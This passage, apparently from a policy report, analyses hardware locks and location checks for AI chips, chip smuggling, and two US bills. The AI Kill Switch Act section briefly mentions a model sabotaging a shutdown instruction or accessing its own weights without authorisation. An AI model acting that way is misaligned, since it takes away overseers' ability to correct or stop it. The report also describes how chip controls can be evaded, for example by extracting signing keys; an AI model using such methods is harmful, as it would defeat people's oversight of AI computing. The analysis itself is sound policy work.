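David Dalrymple (davidad), who co-wrote the main report on flexible guarantees, came up with the idea. In his talk *flexHEG*, he suggests that the rules should be updatable "every 10 minutes maybe", so that governments could use them in an emergency. With three-month updates, an owner could ignore a new rule for up to three months. Ten-minute updates would nearly remove that delay, but they would create 144 chances a day to change the rules, and few governments could review a change properly in ten minutes. If each update also expired after ten minutes, a brief broadcast failure would stop every chip that depended on it.

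### Whoever controls the updates controls the lock

A restriction that a properly signed update can lift is not a hardware lock. It lasts only as long as the approvers want it to, and they can come under the same pressure as Anthropic did. If each of three approvers had an independent 30% chance of giving in, the chance that all three would give in is 0.3³, or 2.7%. But a shared fear of a fourth state might persuade them all at once, so their decisions may not be independent.

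Member states could also use the power to change rules against one another. If they share 15 votes and a new rule needs ten, a state with five votes cannot block a rule that slows down a type of chip or model that it mainly uses. *International Security Applications* predicts that major states will insist on a veto for this reason. But if every approver has a veto, no new restriction can pass until the approver least worried about the risk agrees to it.

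Licences for individual machines are easier to abuse than general rules, because they let an authority single out one owner. A government could deny licences to a company that had criticised it. *International Security Applications* suggests accepting a licence from any one of several major states, so that a chip would be disabled only if all of them refused. This would also weaken a safety restriction, since an owner would need only one friendly state to escape it.

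Davidad would publish the rules, though some test data could stay confidential, and design the hardware so that no update could turn it into a tool for covert surveillance. Updates could also permanently rule out certain future rules, so that governments could make credible promises about how they would use the system. Petrie and colleagues think such limits are probably infeasible in early versions. Engineers would have to define a term like "backdoor" precisely enough for a chip to detect one, and put the definition in a bottom layer of firmware that nobody can update, where any error would be permanent. Even if the engineering worked, the parties who set the rules might not agree to limit their own future choices.

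A guaranteed minimum of computing has a similar problem. Having the chip always allow small jobs, whatever the approvers decided, would protect ordinary users from a hostile majority. But *Technical Options* points out that nobody could patch a flaw in this minimum without the users' cooperation. The right level would also be hard to set, because a high minimum would leave little computing to govern and a low one would give users little protection.

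### A comparison in dollars

Whether permanence is worthwhile depends partly on how often each kind of mistake happens. Suppose a trigger has fired and a company must choose between a permanent lock and a reversible one. Let p be the chance that the trigger fired in error, and L the loss from a permanent lock that should never have closed. If the trigger fired correctly, let q be the chance that someone wrongly lifts a reversible lock, and H the resulting harm.

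The expected cost of permanence is pL. The expected cost of reversibility is (1 − p)qH, because wrongly lifting the lock does harm only if the restriction was justified. Permanence is better when

(1 − p)qH > pL.

If p = 0.1, L = $300 million and q = 0.05 (values invented for this example), permanence has an expected cost of $30 million and reversibility has an expected cost of 0.045H. Permanence is therefore better if H exceeds about $667 million.

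The table shows how large H must be for other values of p and q, with L still at $300 million.

| Chance the trigger was wrong (p) | q = 1% | q = 5% | q = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $303 million | $61 million | $15 million |
| 10% | $3.3 billion | $667 million | $167 million |
| 40% | $20 billion | $4 billion | $1 billion |

Doubling q halves the harm needed to justify permanence. A change in p has a larger effect when p is high, because the formula depends on the odds p/(1 − p).

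The value of p is easy to underestimate because it depends on how many models are dangerous. With the single monthly test from the earlier example, a safe model had a 38% chance of a false alarm within two years. If half of all tested models cross the threshold, and the test always catches them, about 28% of triggers are wrong. If only one model in ten crosses it, 77% are wrong. Requiring two independent tests to agree would reduce these shares to about 1% and 8%.

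For a catastrophe, the formula favours permanence almost automatically. If H is $1 trillion and p is 0.1, permanence is better as soon as the chance of a wrongful lifting exceeds one in 30,000. That should arouse suspicion, because the formula assumes that a permanent lock always prevents the harm. Let r be the chance that someone breaks or wrongly opens the permanent lock, and s the share of the harm that locking these particular machines prevents. The condition becomes

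(1 − p)(q − r)sH > pL.

With r = 0.02, the harm H in the original example must exceed $1.1 billion instead of $667 million. Changing s can have a much greater effect. If copies of the model are running elsewhere and the lock prevents only 1% of the harm, H must exceed $67 billion even if nobody can break the lock. *The Open-Weight Paradox* warns that restrictions can also drive users towards smuggled chips and unsupervised providers. In that case, s might be negative.

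The model leaves out the evaluator's reluctance to pull a trigger that nobody can undo. Suppose a model really has crossed the threshold. Evaluators report it 90% of the time if the lock is reversible, but 60% of the time if it is permanent. With the reversible lock, the model ends up unrestricted if the evaluators stay silent or someone lifts the lock, which has a probability of

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 14.5%.

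With the permanent lock, the probability is 40%, even if nobody breaks it. Permanence reduces the danger only if the reporting rate stays above 85.5%, and a drop of less than five percentage points would cancel the benefit.

The owner bears L, while strangers may suffer most of H, so an owner who considers only her own losses will choose a reversible lock more often than the formula justifies. The formula also omits the loss when a justified restriction remains in place after it is no longer needed. L is smaller if an authorised technician can reopen the machine within weeks, but making authorised unlocking quick and cheap probably raises r as well.

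### Designs between the two

A tighten-only rule, the ratchet described earlier, lets approvers respond to new dangers but not undo a restriction. A chip can easily check that a new limit on operations is lower than the old one, but a rule about permitted kinds of training is much harder to check, because the chip would need a precise way to decide which of two texts is stricter.

*International Security Applications* describes the opposite ratchet, in which rules can only become looser. This is easier to build because the owner chooses which updates to install and would ignore stricter ones. A tighten-only design therefore also needs expiry dates or licences that require the latest version. It resists later pressure to loosen the rules, but dishonest approvers could still tighten them until the chip was useless. A guaranteed minimum would limit that abuse, but it has the drawbacks already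 described.

Delayed sealing starts with a reversible restriction and makes it permanent after a review. If the review takes 90 days and catches 80% of wrong triggers, the chance that a wrong trigger leads to a permanent restriction falls from 10% to 2%. In the example, sealing is then worthwhile if H exceeds only 0.02 × $300 million ÷ (0.9 × 0.05), or about $133 million.

A deadline that everyone knows is a weakness, because people who want to lift the restriction will concentrate their efforts on those 90 days. If all the wrongful liftings happen before the deadline, sealing afterwards prevents none of them. The chip should also need a second signed message before it burns any fuses, and stay restricted but unsealed until that message arrives.

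Petrie and colleagues propose fixed-term commitments, in which an owner adopts a rule that she cannot revoke for, say, six months, and the hardware can prove this to her rivals. Each party would agree to renew its commitment some time before it expired, so a failure to renew would warn the others. An owner who set the wrong threshold would be bound by it for only a few months, but her rivals would also have only a few months of certainty.

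A manufacturer could also seal only the most dangerous functions. A fuse might permanently limit the links between servers, while updatable rules controlled which models could run. If this reduced the loss from a false alarm from $300 million to $30 million, the harm needed to justify the fuse would fall to $67 million, provided the limit prevented the same harm. That condition might hold for large training runs, but it would not hold in the virus example.

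*International Security Applications* suggests separating chips for AI research from those that only run finished models. Then a mistaken lock on the research chips would not interrupt services that hospitals or power companies rely on. The chips for finished models could have a permanent list of approved models that no later update could block. Petrie and colleagues warn, however, that people may not discover how dangerous a model is until long after its release. A permanent approval would then let it keep running.

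## Which machines could carry the lock, and who would require it

The AI chips now in data centres have no hardware lock, so any requirement for one would have to deal with those chips as well as future ones. In 2024 CNAS suggested starting with firmware updates, then moving to hardware that reveals tampering, and hardening later generations of chips until inspections became less necessary.

### Firmware, enclosure or new chip

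An H100 already has much of what it needs to enforce a licence. According to Ansari, Nvidia fuses keys into the chip at manufacture, the chip checks that its firmware is signed, and it can prove to an outsider what it is running. A firmware update could use these features to make the chip check for a licence and slow down without one. In one scheme Ansari describes, a chip whose licence has expired runs at 1% of its normal performance.

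Such an update would not be a hardware lock, because a later update could remove it. If the chip had unused fuses, the update could burn one when a trigger arrived and check it at every start, but the check would still be code. Someone also has to install the update. A manufacturer can do so before shipping, but an owner who expects to be restricted has a strong reason to keep the old version.

Firmware is better suited to proving where a chip is. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, so if the round trip takes t seconds, the chip is at most

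d = ct/2

away, where c is the speed of light. A reply to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres, which rules out Hong Kong, about 2,600 kilometres away. An owner can delay the reply and seem further off, but cannot speed it up. The think tank IAPS, in *Location Verification for AI Chips*, judges software for this feasible and relatively cheap. Ansari cites an estimate of under $1 million over several years, with several dozen servers. The weak point is the signing key. If someone extracts it, as Buhren and Krachenfels did with AMD's, another device in Singapore can answer for a chip in Shenzhen.

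An existing chip could also go into a sealed enclosure with a security processor that has its own fuses. This could meet the definition of the lock if the processor controlled everything the chip needed. At two hours per server, fitting enclosures to a million chips in eight-chip servers would take 250,000 hours, or about 125 technicians working for a year. That labour is affordable, but the enclosures are harder. Ansari quotes an expectation from Petrie, Aarne and colleagues that high physical security "could take several years". The owner would also have to hand over the machine for the work.

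Only a new chip can have fuses right beside the circuits they stop, or permanent limits on its cache and links. Ansari classes such off-switches as "requires R&D", meaning they are technically plausible but have no working prototype. Ansari ranks limits on links inside the chip lower, as speculative.

| Route | What it could add | Can software reopen it? | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware update | Licences, location checks, slower running | Yes, with a signed update | Soonest |
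| Enclosure around an existing chip | A guarded record and a processor to enforce it | Not if the processor's rules are fixed | Several years for high security |
| New chip | Fuses and limits among the working circuits | Not if the circuits work as designed | 18 months to four years, then time to spread |

### Three years after the first estimate

The estimate of 18 months to four years in the last row comes from a CNAS report published in January 2024. Ansari's April 2026 taxonomy repeats it and adds a further four years before enough of the new chips are in use. The taxonomy credits both figures to Aarne and colleagues, apparently meaning the same CNAS report, so it isn't independent support for the estimate.

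Counting from publication, the short end of CNAS's estimate passed in July 2025 and the long end falls in January 2028. The products that have appeared so far are software. In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, which lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and can indicate the country a chip is in. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for location checks, says that working prototypes run on H100s. Neither is a hardened module that stops the chip. This doesn't show that CNAS was wrong, because CNAS assumed a determined effort by leading firms, and none appears to have made one.

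If firms began in January 2027, the first suitable chips would arrive between July 2028 and January 2031 by the same estimate, and widespread use would follow between July 2032 and January 2035. OpenAI reported that Astra had reached its Critical level in September 2026, so a lock that firms start developing now would arrive years after the first models that might have triggered it.

### How long the unlocked chips would matter

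Suppose that from some date every new chip from the participating countries has a lock. The unlocked share of the world's chips then falls at a rate that depends on how fast the total grows, not on how large it is. Let G be the factor by which the total grows each year and f the share of additional chips that come from elsewhere without a lock. If no chip retires, the unlocked share after t years is

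u(t) = f + (1 − f)/Gᵗ.

The table compares a stock that doubles every year with one that grows by 30%.

| Years after the first locked chips | Doubling, f = 0 | Doubling, f = 10% | 30% growth, f = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 33% | 63% |
| 4 | 6% | 16% | 42% |
| 6 | 2% | 11% | 29% |

Huawei's shipments of AI accelerators in China nearly doubled in a year, from more than 300,000 in the first half of 2025 to 572,000 in the same period of 2026. The figures come from Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman's column against new chip controls. They cover one company's sales, so they are only a rough guide to growth in the whole stock of accelerators.

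Fast growth makes the unlocked share fall sooner once locked chips ship, but it also means that more unlocked chips are built while the lock is being developed. If the stock doubles every year, it grows 2.8-fold during 18 months of development and 16-fold during four years.

The share of chips that are unlocked can also mislead, because a small share can still be a large number. Suppose 10 million unlocked chips exist when the first locked one ships. If the total doubles every year, there are 160 million chips after four years, and the old ones make up 6%. Even if a tenth of the old chips fail or are scrapped each year, about 6.6 million still work. Petrie wanted to keep a secret project from using 10,000. At that rate of loss, the old stock would take about 66 years to shrink to 10,000, and at 50% a year it would take about ten.

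How much those chips matter depends on the danger. At the six-month doubling time given earlier, the largest training runs would need 256 times as much compute after four years, so old chips would soon be poorly suited to them. But unlocked chips matter for as long as they work if the danger is a model that can guide someone through making a virus. Such a model will run as well on the same server in 2032 as it did in 2026, and better algorithms may let a smaller server do the same job.

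### Smuggled chips and foreign chips

Smuggled chips are the hardest part of the old stock to reach, because nobody can fit an enclosure to a machine without knowing where it is. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites one estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. That is over 45 times Petrie's 10,000, and the chips would have as much computing power as one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026.

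The number is uncertain because researchers have to infer the smuggling that nobody detected from the smuggling that somebody did. Prosecutors and journalists have uncovered more than ten schemes, which set a minimum. If these account for D chips and a fraction h of all smuggling stays hidden, the total is

D/(1 − h).

Feldgoise gives 50% and 90% as examples of how much might be hidden. The total would be twice D at 50% and ten times D at 90%, a fivefold difference for the same detected cases. Nvidia told MIT Technology Review in October that authorities and the press had found only insignificant diversion, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). By 3 December its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was telling senators that he believed smugglers were moving computers with its chips, according to Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny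 over AI and national security* (2026).

A chip smuggled after locks become standard would still contain its lock, but its owner would block the trigger, so only an expiring licence would be likely to stop the chip from working.

The unlocked share can't fall below the share of chips that come from countries that never agreed to the lock, so it is always at least 10% in the two columns of the table where f is 10%. This minimum was low while a few companies dominated advanced manufacturing. Ansari lists TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States as of 2023, and warns that this concentration may keep hardware rules enforceable for about as long as the development work takes. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) is more pessimistic and predicts that people will get round any single point of control.

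A lock might itself raise the floor by encouraging foreign manufacturers to sell chips without one. After Congress put satellites under weapons-export rules in 1998, according to the Townhall column, foreign manufacturers marketed satellites without American parts. Customers who disliked those rules would probably object even more to a chip that an American evaluator could permanently restrict. CNAS proposes that the US government promise access to export markets to manufacturers that build in specified security features. That incentive would help persuade manufacturers, but not buyers who have an unrestricted alternative.

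### What two American bills require

Two bills before the US Congress in December 2026 come closest to the subject, but neither requires a permanent lock or one triggered by a capability threshold.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July as H.R. 9917, deals with AI developers. According to its official summary, it would require certain entities to "maintain a technical capability with respect to shutting down certain technology". It applies to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop and earn their operator at least $500 million a year. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* lists what these companies must be able to do, from blocking accounts and disabling single capabilities to cutting the computing power a model gets or shutting it down. The company itself controls the switch and carries out any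 order to use it.

The Department of Homeland Security could issue such an order after a "covered incident", for example when a model sabotages an instruction to shut down, gains unauthorised access to its own weights, or causes at least ten deaths or $100 million of damage through unintended conduct. The response must be proportionate. The U.S. House text also provides for moving an operation to a backup or an earlier version of the system, and requires the department to publish voluntary shutdown standards within 180 days.

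These measures are reversible, and a past event triggers them. Broadband Breakfast reports that a covered incident must occur outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". The bill therefore excludes evaluation results, the evidence that would close a capability lock. In the virus example, the department could not use its emergency power based on the test alone. In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Its sponsor, Ted Lieu, wanted it passed before the new Congress begins on 3 January, when unfinished bills lapse.

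Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in the House in May 2025 to make manufacturers verify the location of exported AI chips, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The bill does not address what the chips do. The Senate version, as introduced, would also make exporters report credible evidence of diversion or tampering, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill in March 2026 with an instruction to the Commerce Department to study further safeguards, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. The bill does not require a lock, though that study is the most obvious place for one to come up.

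By early December the act was close to becoming law as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. The Senate's version already included it. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, reports that the last committee chairman whose approval was needed approved the act on 3 December, and that negotiators had made minimal changes. Congress had not yet released or passed the final bill. Nvidia led a successful effort to remove a different chip measure from the previous year's bill, so the negotiators' approval did not quite guarantee that the act would stay in.

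As Eastland describes it, the act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring on advanced AI chips sent abroad. An earlier account, Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), lists inspections, company attestations and location signals as alternatives. CSET compared five kinds of method and found that only physical inspections and the timed signals described above were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Inventory tools fell short on security. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed signals. If the final text accepts inventory monitoring, a company could comply by using a method that CSET considers too weak.

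Even the strongest version would only locate a chip. Infobae points out that the act would not give anyone the power to disable a chip found in the wrong country.

### What supporters, industry and Nvidia want

Sponsors of the Chip Security Act argue that smuggling is helping China's AI industry. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, points to his committee's finding that the Chinese developer DeepSeek used restricted Nvidia chips. In a release from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, one supporter of the AI Kill Switch Act raises a different worry, that no law guarantees the companies with the most powerful models can shut them down. Another supporter compares the bill to brakes, which let a car go fast.

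Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute doubts that government-ordered brakes would work in time. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), he says officials are very unlikely to be able to use the bill immediately against a cyber intrusion. He also expects companies to meet only the legal minimum instead of competing on safety.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* adds that a chip's location means little without context, because a chip in Singapore may serve an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that the industry is asking for proof at global scale while opposing the deployment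 that would supply it. That reply is fair for location checks, which have prototypes, but "untested" would be accurate for a hardware lock because no complete prototype exists.

In August 2025, Nvidia's chief security officer wrote that building kill switches and backdoors into chips would be "a gift to hackers", according to Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026), which republishes reporting by Semafor. This is a strong objection to a one-way lock. A hacker who stole the keys to an ordinary kill switch could stop thousands of chips until someone restored them, but one who stole the keys to a lock's trigger could leave each chip needing a technician and a new part. Requiring signatures from two separate evaluators makes such an attack harder but still possible.

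Nvidia has been less consistent about tracking. Former congressional staff told Semafor that the company said in 2025 that it was impossible to locate chips, and that the tracking would be easy to fool anyway. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and cosponsor of the Chip Security Act, told MIT Technology Review for its report of 12 November 2026 that Nvidia's reaction in private technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this" (Bot Mutiny, *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking*, 2026). Foster wants the bill to pass, Nvidia put nothing in writing, and it did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm his account.

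Nvidia's later conduct makes the account more believable. On 30 November the company announced that it would require customers who rent out AI computing outside the United States to adopt Fleet Intelligence, which can track processors for US government audits. Moolenaar says Huang has also softened his opposition to laws against diversion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia made a secret agreement with the Chinese Communist Party*. This is consistent with Nvidia's position on kill switches, since a chip can report its location without anyone being able to turn it off.

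Foster wants to go further. Reuters reported that his 2025 plan would also have prevented chips from starting without a proper licence under export controls. He now intends to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced AI chip, which the chip would verify before it could connect. Chips would then have the "locked unless permitted" default described earlier, and a manufacturer that had built the licence check into its circuits could add a fuse that ends the licence. But the licence would control who may use a chip and where, regardless of which model it runs, and a chip that lost its licence could be restored with a new one.
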